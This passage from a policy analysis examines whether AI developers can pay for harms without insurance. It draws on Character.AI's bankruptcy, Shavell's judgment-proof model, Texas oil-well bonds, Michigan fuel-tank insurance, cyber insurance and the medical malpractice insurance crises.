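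This result only partly supports limiting AI developers' liability. Pilots control most of what causes a crash and are on board when it happens. A hospital that deploys a diagnostic model is in a similar position, because it can check the model's answers and will lose patients if it doesn't. But a person whose bank account is emptied by someone using an AI model has no control over how the developer trained the model. The Act also limited liability only for old aircraft, so manufacturers still had reason to design new ones well. The study therefore cannot show what would happen if a developer had no liability for its latest model.

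### What AI developers do now

**Large developers can pay claims from their own funds.** They hold a lot of cash and can raise more. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and generated $3.9 billion in cash from its business in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. At its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, it could recover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement by raising prices about 2% for a year. That is similar to what most of the risk managers reported in 1987, and it explains why a frontier developer can absorb such a claim.

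AI developers limit their liability by contract, with consumers as well as businesses. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the past twelve months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's cap was the same except that it counted six months' payments. A user of a free chatbot could therefore claim at most $100 under the contract, where the law allowed such a term. Light aircraft manufacturers could not do this because they rarely had a contract with the person who crashed. But contracts bind only those who agree to them, and courts may not enforce them against children. A mother told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that the chatbot company Character.AI had relied on terms her 15-year-old son accepted, which capped its liability at $100. The company denied having asserted that limit.

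Developers take on more liability when they promise to cover copyright claims against their business customers. Like an insurer, the developer sets conditions. Microsoft, for example, requires customers to keep its content filters on. These indemnities help developers sell models to businesses whose own insurers have begun to exclude AI, but the losses are highly correlated. If a court decides that a model's output infringes copyright, every customer who used it may seek payment from the developer at once.

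**Restricting or delaying products.** Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may delay, restrict or cancel a model's release if tests show that the model needs more work, and that this could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes. The stated reason is safety, and nothing suggests that a lack of insurance led to the policy, though a company that would have to pay for an accident itself has one more reason to follow it. Character.AI is a clearer case of legal pressure changing a product. After families sued, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a republished CNN story. Regulators had also pushed the company to check users' ages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

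**Seeking limits on liability.** In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would have protected AI developers from some lawsuits over tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers published certain information about their models. That year OpenAI also asked the federal government for relief from the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures. Bot Mutiny reports that the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI in copyright litigation, arguing that training on copyrighted text does not violate federal law.

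In the 1980s, Cessna could point to a production line it had closed and ask Congress for help reopening it. The leading AI developers cannot yet say that a lack of insurance has forced them out of a market, because they are growing quickly without full cover. Smaller companies may have a stronger case, but they have less money to spend on lobbying.

### Who can survive uninsured?

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, many modelled on celebrities or fictional characters. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families also sued, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle five of these cases. Google, a co-defendant that had hired back the company's two founders, joined the settlement, according to Law360's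 *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, but the evidence does not show that uninsured lawsuits caused its failure. The company told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its shortage of cash. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's filings also acknowledge that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

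The company's accounts support this. Between January and August 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue from all sources had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Even in its best month, it would have fallen about $4 million short before any legal costs. The lawsuits may still have hurt it indirectly, by making investors reluctant or leading it to turn away teenage users, but nobody has measured those effects.

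| | Anthropic | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | $131 billion on hand | $50–100 million in assets |
| Cash flow | +$3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 | about −$8–9 million a month by August 2026 |
| Claims settled | $1.5 billion to authors | Five family suits, amounts undisclosed |
| Cost of a $300 million judgment | 0.2% of its cash | 3 to 6 times its assets |

A large developer without insurance can lose a major case and continue much as before, while a small one can fail because of a single judgment or even the cost of defending itself. Large developers can also offer indemnities that customers believe. If Character.AI had promised to pay a business customer's copyright claims in full, the promise would have been worth little by October 2026. When customers want proof that a supplier can pay for its mistakes, a small company needs an insurance certificate, but a company with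 $131 billion can show its accounts. When insurers withdraw, business therefore tends to move to the few largest developers, which makes it more likely that one faulty model will cause many losses at once.

The coverage limits insurers are willing to sell are closer to what small developers need than to what large ones need. A $50 million policy would be trivial for Anthropic but could have covered much of what a company like Character.AI had to lose. However, small developers with risky products and little money for audits have difficulty finding an insurer that will sell to them.

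Anthropic is also less financially secure than its cash suggests, because its computing commitments are about six times as large and it relies on future customers and investors to meet them. An accident that led to a $50 billion bill would probably drive both away. Anthropic could pay the bill today, but it might then be unable to pay its suppliers, who would become creditors alongside the victims.

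### Claims against a bankrupt developer

When a US company files for bankruptcy, the law automatically halts most lawsuits against it. Injured people must submit claims to the bankruptcy court by a deadline, although a different federal court decides how much a claim for injury or death is worth. Lenders with collateral are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy, including the company's lawyers. Injured people are normally unsecured creditors and share what remains with suppliers and lenders without collateral, in proportion to what each is owed.

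Suppose a bankrupt developer owes $60 million to suppliers and $100 million to injured people, all unsecured, and has $40 million left to pay them. Everyone receives 25 cents on the dollar, so the injured people get $25 million. If the developer had bought a $50 million liability policy, the insurer would still have to pay after the bankruptcy. The injured people would get that $50 million, plus about $18 million from the developer for the rest of their claims, and suppliers would receive more too. So insurance matters most to victims when the company cannot pay its debts, which is also when its promise to pay from its own funds is worth least.

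Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debts, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company held an auction at the start of December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney as the buyer of a $20 million licence and some other assets. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two bids would therefore bring in at most $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's debts even before the costs of the bankruptcy case. The court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

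The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the court agrees, the buyer can run the same chatbots without taking on the old debts, and people with existing claims must seek payment from the sale proceeds. This usually raises the price, because buyers don't want to inherit lawsuits, so it can help creditors as a group. However, it also means that the chatbots' new owner isn't responsible for harm they caused before the sale.

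How much the families will recover is uncertain. Those who settled in January may already have their money, and Google can still pay what it agreed to, because the bankruptcy does not release it. A family with an unpaid settlement or an undecided suit against Character.AI alone would normally have to claim as an unsecured creditor. State regulators are better placed to influence the product, since bankruptcy does not generally stop them from enforcing consumer protection law, but they would also struggle to collect a fine.

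People who have not yet noticed any harm have the weakest position, as Piper's bankruptcy showed. Tens of thousands of the company's aircraft were still flying, and some would certainly crash. A representative appointed for future victims asked for about $100 million, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1995 that people with no connection to Piper before its bankruptcy had no claim in the case. The appeals court that covers Delaware, where Character.AI filed, has since held that a claim can arise when someone is exposed to a product, even if the injury appears later. A teenager who used the chatbots in 2025 and becomes ill in 2028 might therefore have had a claim in 2026 without knowing it, and by 2028 the company may have no money left.

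## Does an uninsured developer take more care or less?

A judgment-proof company has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond what its assets can cover. Going without insurance gives it more reason to avoid smaller accidents, because it pays for them itself. But it also means that no insurer encourages it to be safer by inspecting it, setting conditions or lowering its premium when it improves.

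CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States, and says it is now "regulating by withdrawal". That may be true for a small software company that cannot sell to hospitals without proof of insurance. Frontier developers have kept releasing models with very little insurance, so how much care they take depends mostly on what they themselves could lose.

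### Losses that stop at a company's assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models a company that can make an accident less likely by spending more on care. Let x be its yearly spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the harm an accident does to others. The best level of care minimises society's total cost, x + p(x)L. If the company's assets, A, are smaller than L, it can pay only A after an accident. A risk-neutral company, one that cares only about its average result, therefore minimises x + p(x)A instead and spends too little on care. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that leads to $100,000 of liability exactly like one that leads to $30,000.

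A safety measure benefits society if it costs less than the reduction in the chance of an accident multiplied by L, but it benefits the company only if it costs less than that reduction multiplied by the smaller of A and L.

The hypothetical developer has $20 billion and faces a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs others $50 billion. A safety measure costing $150 million a year would halve that chance to 0.5%. The measure would save society an average of 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million a year, which is more than it costs. But because the developer can lose no more than it has, it would save only 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million a year, so it declines. It would need at least $30 billion at stake to recover the cost of the measure.

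Thin assets also affect whether a company sells a dangerous product at all. Suppose the model that might cause the accident earns the developer $300 million a year. Its expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer counts only $200 million of that and releases the model. Society would be better off without the model unless customers get at least $200 million a year more from it than they pay for it.

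These calculations assume strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so care is worth more to it. If courts treated the $150 million measure as the minimum for reasonable care, adopting it would save the developer the entire $200 million it expects to lose each year, so it would adopt the measure. It would do so with assets of $15 billion, compared with $30 billion under strict liability. But this works only if courts know which precautions are reasonable and can tell after an accident whether the company took them, and for AI they have little basis for judging either. Negligence also doesn't stop a careful company from selling a product that does more harm than good.

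### What a premium changes

Now suppose the developer has $20 billion of insurance that starts paying once its own assets run out, and that the insurer charges only for expected losses. The premium is $200 million a year, or $100 million with the safety measure. The measure saves the developer $100 million on the premium and $100 million on its own expected losses, for a total of $200 million, so the developer adopts it. If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has adopted the measure, it has to charge the same premium either way. The developer then saves only the $100 million of its own expected losses, and again does not adopt the measure.

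| The developer's position | Yearly saving from the measure | Adopts it for $150 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, strict liability | $100 million | No |
| No insurance, negligence, with the measure as the legal standard | $200 million | Yes |
| $20 billion of cover above its assets, risk-priced premium | $200 million | Yes |
| $20 billion of cover above its assets, flat premium | $100 million | No |
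| Cover for the full $50 billion, risk-priced premium | $250 million | Yes |
| Cover for the full $50 billion, flat premium | Nothing | No |

Full cover at a flat premium is worse for safety than no insurance, because the developer bears none of the cost of an accident and pays the same premium however careful it is. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company worth $200 million that is legally required to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot see how well the company trains its operators, the company may spend less on training than it would have with its own $200 million at risk.

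Insurance that starts only where a company's assets run out cannot reduce its incentive to prevent accidents, because it covers only losses the company would never have paid. Most liability policies start much lower, after a modest retention. If the hypothetical developer had $20 billion of ordinary cover at a flat premium, a $10 billion accident would cost it almost nothing, so it would have less reason to prevent such accidents than an uninsured company.

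OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million is too small to make it much more or less careful. Even if its insurers matched the premium perfectly to the risk, halving a 1% yearly chance of a $300 million claim would save OpenAI about $1.5 million a year in premiums, a hundredth of what the hypothetical measure costs.

The largest developers are also unlikely to buy much more cover by choice. With the risk-priced policy, the hypothetical developer would pay $100 million for the premium and $150 million for the safety measure, and would still expect to lose $100 million of its own. That totals $350 million a year, compared with $200 million with no insurance and no extra care. The benefits of the policy would go to other people, who would suffer half as many accidents and receive $40 billion after one instead of $20 billion. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral company whose assets are smaller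 than the harm never buys cover, even at a price equal to the expected losses, and that a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets exceed a certain level.

### Oil wells and fuel tanks

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond, a financial firm's promise to pay for damage or cleanup if the producer doesn't. The firms that sold these bonds charged more to producers with weak finances or a poor safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the change to test whether producers had been relying on bankruptcy to escape the cost of accidents. Each producer had to comply at its next annual licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had chosen the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare similar companies that came under the rule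 at different times.

About one producer in ten normally left the industry each year. The bond requirement raised this rate by 5 to 7 percentage points, and nearly all the extra departures were small companies. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Before the rule, departing companies abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month for the state to deal with, and afterwards they abandoned about three a month.

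Accidents and pollution also fell. Producers' rate of water protection violations fell by about 24%, almost entirely among small companies. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* also compares Texas with Louisiana, which had no such change in the law, and puts the fall in blowouts at 51%. The blowout figures are weaker evidence than the departures because they are statewide totals, which other changes in Texas at the time could have affected.

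Some small producers became more careful. Others, including many with the worst records, sold their wells or closed, and larger companies with better records took over most of the production. Output among the smallest 80% of producers fell by about 5%, but Boomhower thinks some of the lost production may have cost society more than it was worth. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can also keep out companies with few assets whose work would have been worthwhile.

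A bond is also somewhat stricter than ordinary insurance. After paying for the damage, the firm that issued the bond can usually demand its money back from the producer, so the producer bears the loss unless it is bankrupt. An AI developer with liability insurance would not have to repay its insurer.

The Texas producers needed financial backing for the first time, whereas petrol stations in Michigan already had cover and only the way they paid for it changed. That makes the stations a good test of flat against risk-priced premiums. In the late 1980s, the federal government required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that covered any owner for the same fee, usually about $100 a tank each year, and raised the rest through fuel taxes. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 its owners had to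 buy private insurance. Illinois kept its fund going by raising its fuel tax.

Private insurers charged much more to insure riskier tanks. One insurer's yearly rates in 2004 ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. For an owner choosing a new tank, the lower premiums on a double-walled one were worth more than $5,300 over 30 years, and the tank cost about $3,000 more than a single-walled one.

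Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, followed about 236,000 tanks in the three states over 14 years. After the switch, the share of tanks that leaked in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states. They estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Owners could not choose between the two systems, so the difference isn't just due to careful owners preferring one of them. The result matches the running example, in which the developer adopts the measure only if its premium depends on safety.

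Fines and inspections may not get the same result. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) point out in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that small companies can escape fines through bankruptcy and that regulators don't have enough staff to check every station's equipment. Regulators can much more easily check that a station has an insurance certificate. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther too found that insurance reduced leaks.

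Both industries consist mostly of small businesses. The middle fifth of Texas producers earned between about $86,000 and $251,000 a year, and the largest producers hardly changed their behaviour when the bond became compulsory. The evidence therefore applies more directly to small AI companies with risky products than to Anthropic or Google.

### Leaving the danger to smaller companies

A large company can also protect its assets by letting a smaller one do its dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that make workers ill many years after exposure. By the time the workers sue, a small contractor may have closed or spent its money. In the US economy between 1967 and 1980, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky industries. The link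 is suggestive, but federal workplace safety rules arrived at about the same time and may also have given large companies a reason to hand over dangerous work.

More recently, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked transfers of oil wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. Old wells that produce little tend to pass to companies with lower revenue, and recently transferred wells are 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than others. Plugging a typical well costs $22,000 to $180,000, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Some transfers make sense for other reasons, since a small company may be able to run an old well more cheaply. But transferred wells produce about as much as similar wells that stay with their owners, so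 a longer useful life is unlikely to explain why fewer of them are plugged.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied large companies after a US Supreme Court decision made it harder to hold some parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The affected subsidiaries then released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution, apparently because they spent less on controlling it, not because they produced more. This fits Shavell's model closely, because the main change was in how much money the owners could lose.

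An AI developer could put a risky product in a subsidiary with little money, or leave it to small customers who build on its models. Injured people can sometimes also sue the richer company, as the families who sued Character.AI did with Google. Shavell lists extending liability in this way as one possible remedy, and says it reduces risk to the extent that the richer company can control what the smaller one does.

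### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Trout describes a long-running dispute among law professors over how often insurers succeed in this. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can do much of a regulator's work, because they have to estimate the harm, decide which precautions are worthwhile and watch what customers do. They cited insurers that enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz responded in 2022 with cases in which insurers failed to check on their customers, set prices too low to win business, or encouraged safety paperwork that did little except protect the customer in court.

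Both sides agree that insurers sometimes reduce harm but dispute how often. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) points to US car insurers, who funded crash ratings and campaigned for airbags, and notes that deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the twentieth century. Roads, seat belts and emergency medicine also improved over that period, so the insurers' share of the fall is unknown. The fuel tank study is better evidence because it compares similar places with and without risk-priced insurance.

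Cyber insurance is probably the closest precedent for AI, and it is less encouraging. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to find ways to expand the market, hoping that insurers would reward good security with lower premiums. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that it did little to improve security. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which might record that a company used multi-factor authentication but not that some old accounts lacked it. They set most premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. In 2019 and 2020 they failed to foresee a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, and had to double or triple many premiums.

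After a breach, the lawyers insurers hired sometimes kept investigators from recording what had gone wrong, for fear that someone suing the customer would obtain the report. This made it harder for insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect similar problems with AI, because companies don't have to report most incidents, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and insurers may avoid intrusive checks so as not to lose customers. Testudo's promise not to put customers through invasive audits is an early sign of this last problem.

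Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently become better at it. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication. Trout also argues that crude premiums do some good. A premium based on a company's size and sales rises as the company deploys more of a dangerous product, so it discourages too much risky activity, even though it doesn't reward care. If the law made the invented developer buy cover for the full $50 billion, a flat premium of $500 million would stop it from releasing a model that earned $300 million a year, but would give it no reason to adopt the $150 million measure.

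Shavell's model predicts the difference between tanks and computers. Insurers can easily reward customers for buying equipment, but rewarding behaviour is much harder. An invoice shows a tank's age and whether it has a second wall, while good computer security depends on what employees do every day. AI safety involves both equipment and behaviour. An insurer could confirm that a developer has paid for outside testing or stores its model on isolated servers, but would find it harder to judge whether managers act on the test results.

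An insurer of frontier developers could inspect its customers more closely than cyber insurers do, because a policy that brings in $200 million a year can pay for a team of engineers to examine a single customer, while a premium of a few thousand dollars pays for little more than a questionnaire. Trout adds that testers can attack a working model fairly cheaply to find its weaknesses, which nobody could do with a nuclear plant. But the insurer would need experts who understand the newest models, and most of those experts work for the companies it would be inspecting.

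### Are the largest AI developers judgment-proof?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, sees AI developers' limited assets as a central problem in making them pay for harm. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, if an AI system killed a million people, compensating the victims would bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the harm was even larger. At $5 million a death, the damages would be $5 trillion, about 38 times Anthropic's cash.

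For smaller catastrophes, whether the argument holds depends on which company caused them. At least one frontier developer has become much richer since Trout considered in 2025 whether such companies would be judgment-proof. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash is more than twice the cost of the hypothetical accident and about 13 times the roughly $10 billion in damage that the NotPetya cyberattack caused worldwide in 2017. A developer with $50 billion or more at stake would save the full $250 million a year from the safety measure, so it would adopt the measure even without insurance.

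A company's cash is only a rough guide to how much its shareholders could lose. They could lose the company's whole value, which can be far larger than its cash when investors expect it to grow. But that value can fall quickly. Because of its computing commitments, even Anthropic could become judgment-proof without any accident if investors lost confidence. The owners of a company already close to bankruptcy have little left to lose by taking risks, and smaller developers may be in that position from the start. Character.AI's owners would have lost about as much from a $300 million judgment as from a $3 billion one.

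### Why a rich developer may still take too little care

Trout lists thin assets as only one of five reasons why AI developers may take too little care. Trout concludes that insurers can help, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would benefit if governments or developers accepted that. However, Trout completed the research before joining the company, with support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

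Trout's first reason is competition for customers. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If extra safety testing delayed a model by a month, and rivals took 5% of that month's revenue, the delay would cost Anthropic about $280 million, more than the invented developer saves under any of the insurance arrangements. Sales that move to a rival are mostly not a loss to society, so the testing could be worthwhile for the public but unprofitable for the company. A premium discount would probably be too small to change this. An insurer that covered all the leading developers could require the same testing from each of them, so none would fall behind by doing it.

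Safety research has a similar problem, because the company that pays for a discovery usually cannot stop its competitors from using it. An insurer that covered several developers would gain from fewer accidents at all of them, so it would have more reason to pay for the research than any one developer has.

Developers also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the whole nuclear industry, and a serious AI accident could do the same to companies that had no part in it. Each developer therefore benefits from its rivals' caution and is tempted to leave the expense to them. Trout compares this to fire insurance, where an insurer that covers a whole street gains from fireproofing one house because the neighbouring houses are safer too. The comparison is weaker for reputation, because a fire insurer pays for the neighbours' houses but a liability insurer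 doesn't pay for customers who abandon AI after someone else's accident. The liability insurer would lose some future premiums if the industry shrank, but that loss is much smaller.

Overconfidence may be the most important problem for a rich developer, because it can persist even when the company has plenty to lose. Suppose the invented developer had $50 billion of its own at stake but believed the yearly chance of an accident was 0.1% instead of 1%. It would expect the safety measure to save it $25 million a year instead of $250 million, and would refuse to pay $150 million for it. Trout thinks founders of young companies are especially prone to overconfidence, and that the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

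An insurer that believed the chance of an accident was 1% would base its premium on that estimate, even if the developer disagreed. For a developer with $20 billion and $20 billion of risk-priced cover, the precaution would cut the premium by only $100 million and save an expected $10 million of the developer's own money, so the developer would still decline it. With cover for the full $30 billion gap, the total expected saving would be $160 million, just enough for the developer to accept. This assumes that the insurer's estimate is better than the developer's, which is uncertain when neither has seen such an accident.

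### Punitive damages and compulsory cover

Weil's main remedy is for courts to award punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the injured person lost, after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. The developer would then pay for the danger while it still had money. Suppose the fault that could cause the $50 billion accident also has a 10% chance each year of causing a warning accident that costs $100 million. The large accident would leave $30 billion unpaid, or $300 million a year on average. If courts added $3 billion in punitive damages to each warning accident, the developer would expect to pay that $300 million a year itself. A safety measure that halved both risks would save it $255 million a year, so the developer would adopt it.

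This would not require an insurer, and the developer could afford the award. But courts would have to estimate how close a small accident came to being a large one, and some catastrophes may happen without a smaller accident first. US courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The award in this example is 30 times the compensation, so either courts or legislators would have to change the rules.

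Weil also supports compulsory insurance, but only together with clear liability. A developer that isn't liable for the harm it causes has no liability to insure, so its premium would not reflect how dangerous it is. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group whose draft report had suggested that insurance alone could make AI companies bear their costs.

An insurer also has a stronger reason to check carefully than an inspector whom the developer pays, because an insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the claims. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which the state can approve up to five private bodies to certify AI companies, and the certificate would help a company defend itself in court. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay these bodies, giving them a reason to be lenient.

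Compulsory cover would be expensive for the largest risks. If investors wanted 5% a year to keep $20 billion available for the invented developer, that would cost about $1 billion a year on top of the $200 million in expected losses, assuming anyone offered the cover. The safety measure would reduce this bill by only about $100 million. A regulator could get the same safety improvement by requiring the measure directly, at a cost of $150 million a year, though victims could then claim no more than the developer's $20 billion. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer rules of this kind and want governments to start with compulsory reports and audits, because regulators don't yet know which safeguards to require either.

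## What happened to doctors and patients when malpractice insurance ran short?

American doctors struggled to get liability insurance in the mid-1970s, the mid-1980s and the early 2000s. Each time, premiums jumped, some insurers left the market, and doctors and state governments had to find other ways to pay injured patients. They tried most of the substitutes that AI developers might use, and researchers have had decades to study the results.

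A typical malpractice policy pays up to $1 million for one incident and $3 million for all the claims in a year. Many hospitals will not let a doctor treat patients without malpractice insurance.

### How the shortages built up

A malpractice claim takes more than five years on average to settle, and some take eight to ten, according to *Medical Malpractice Insurance* (2003), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). An insurer therefore has to set this year's premium before it knows what it will owe for patients treated several years ago.

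Suppose an insurer charges each doctor $10,000 a year, which just covers the claims. The cost of claims then starts rising by 8% a year, and the insurer takes five years to notice. By then a doctor's yearly claims cost $14,700, so the premium has to rise by 47% at once. The insurer has also undercharged each doctor by a total of about $13,400. Malpractice insurers try to keep capital roughly equal to a year's premiums, which here is $10,000 a doctor, so the shortfall would use up all of it.

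In the 1990s, malpractice insurers could charge less than their claims would eventually cost and still report a profit. They had overestimated the cost of claims from the late 1980s and counted the leftover reserves as income, and their bonds paid well. So they competed hard for customers. The largest insurer in Florida cut its premiums for obstetricians by about 3% between 1992 and 1998, while the industry's losses were rising. In December 2001 an official of the St. Paul Companies, one of the two largest malpractice insurers, said that earlier rates had been "unrealistically low", according to KFF Health News' *Doctors Around the Country Deal with Rising Malpractice Insurance Rates*.

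Then interest rates fell, and the 15 largest malpractice insurers' investment returns dropped from 5.6% in 2000 to about 4.0% in 2002. By GAO's method, this would have raised premiums by about 7%, because the insurers' investments were about 4.5 times their yearly premiums. That estimate leaves out earlier declines. At insurers owned by doctors, investment income fell from 49% of premiums in 1995 to 33% in 2000. But even a much larger estimate would explain little of the 165% premium increase that obstetricians around Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, faced between 1999 and 2002.

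St. Paul, which operated nationwide, announced in December 2001 that it would stop selling malpractice insurance. GAO ranked it first or second among malpractice insurers in 24 states. Insurance Journal's *St. Paul Leaves Medical Malpractice Business* (2001) reported that the company was adding $600 million to its reserves for malpractice claims, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Grapple with Malpractice Crisis* (2002) put its loss on the business that year at $940 million. St. Paul sold many other kinds of insurance, so it could drop this one and stay in business. It dropped careful and careless doctors alike. One cancer specialist in Meridian, Mississippi, had paid $40,000 in premiums the year before and said he had never faced a malpractice case, according to Franklin County Times' *Insurance carrier's pullout leaves doctors high and dry*.

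The remaining insurers could not quickly take St. Paul's place because they needed more capital before they could sell more cover, as Winter argued about the 1980s. Doctor-owned insurers had no outside shareholders, so they had to build up capital from profits or from their members. With fewer competitors, the remaining insurers could also raise prices more easily.

### Did lawsuits cause the shortages?

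Malpractice claims clearly rose fast in the 1970s. The insurer St. Paul had one claim pending for every 23 doctors it covered in 1969 and one for every 10 in 1974, according to company figures reproduced in the law article *Medical Malpractice*. Claims rose quickly again in the early 1980s, before the general liability crisis of 1985 and 1986. The evidence for the early 2000s is much more disputed.

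The US health department (HHS) blamed the courts in *Addressing the New Health Care Crisis* and called it "specious" to blame insurers. GAO gave this view some support, finding that losses on claims made up about 78% of the largest insurers' costs and appeared to be the main reason premiums rose in the long run. Insurance Journal's *GAO Report Cites Losses as Primary Driver of Medical Liability Costs* (2003) quotes an industry response that rates "are driven by losses, plain and simple".

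GAO measured losses in two ways, and the two give quite different pictures.

| National malpractice losses, average yearly change after inflation | 1988–1997 | 1998–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid losses | +3.0% | +8.2% |
| Incurred losses | −3.7% | +18.7% |

Paid losses are the cash insurers hand over in a year. Incurred losses are their estimate of what that year's claims will eventually cost, plus corrections to earlier estimates. Incurred losses swung much more widely than paid losses, which suggests that insurers were partly correcting earlier estimates that had been too low. St. Paul, for example, recorded its $600 million loss in 2001, although most of the injuries behind it had probably happened before then.

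*Stability, Not Crisis* (Black, Silver and colleagues, 2005) used better data for one state, Texas, where insurers had to report the malpractice claims they closed. It covered claims from 1988 to 2002. Adjusted for population growth, the number of large payments was roughly constant from 1990 onwards, and their average size hardly changed after inflation. The number of paid claims, large and small, fell from 6.4 a year for every 100 doctors in the early 1990s to 4.6 in 2000–2002, according to University of Texas at Austin's *Study of Texas Medical Malpractice Claims Finds That Neither Claims Nor Jury* (2005). Defence costs rose by more than 4% a year, but that added only about 1% a year to the total cost of a large claim, which would justify a premium increase of about 4% over four years. Premiums at nearly every major insurer roughly doubled around that time, according to Hyman (2021), a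 law professor who worked on the study.

Data on closed claims cannot show what insurers feared from the claims still open in 2002. Richard Anderson, the head of The Doctors Company, the largest doctor-owned malpractice insurer, made a similar point in a debate with Hyman. He argued that premiums may take five to seven years to catch up with a surge in claims, because claims take years to settle and regulators are slow to approve higher rates. But Black and colleagues found no surge in the 1990s, and Hyman adds that paid claims kept falling after 2001, even in states that did not limit damages.

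Insurers also pointed to jury awards. Pew reports that the median award rose from $700,000 to $1 million between 1999 and 2000, by one company's count. But insurers told GAO that, by their estimates, only 5% to 7% of claims ended in a verdict. Doctors won most of those, so juries awarded money in one or two claims out of a hundred. Insurers also rarely pay more than the policy limit. In Texas, jury awards rose somewhat, but the amounts patients received after trials showed little or no trend.

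Lawsuits may have mattered more outside Texas. In Mississippi, insurers' payments rose by 142% between 1998 and 2001, after inflation. Differences in claims also probably explain much of the gap in premiums between places. In 2002 a general surgeon paid $174,300 for cover in Dade County, Florida, and $10,140 in Minnesota. But lawsuits are a poor explanation for why insurance suddenly became so expensive in 2001. The delay between pricing a policy and paying its claims explains that better, and insurers that compete for AI customers now face a similar delay.

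### Insurers owned by doctors

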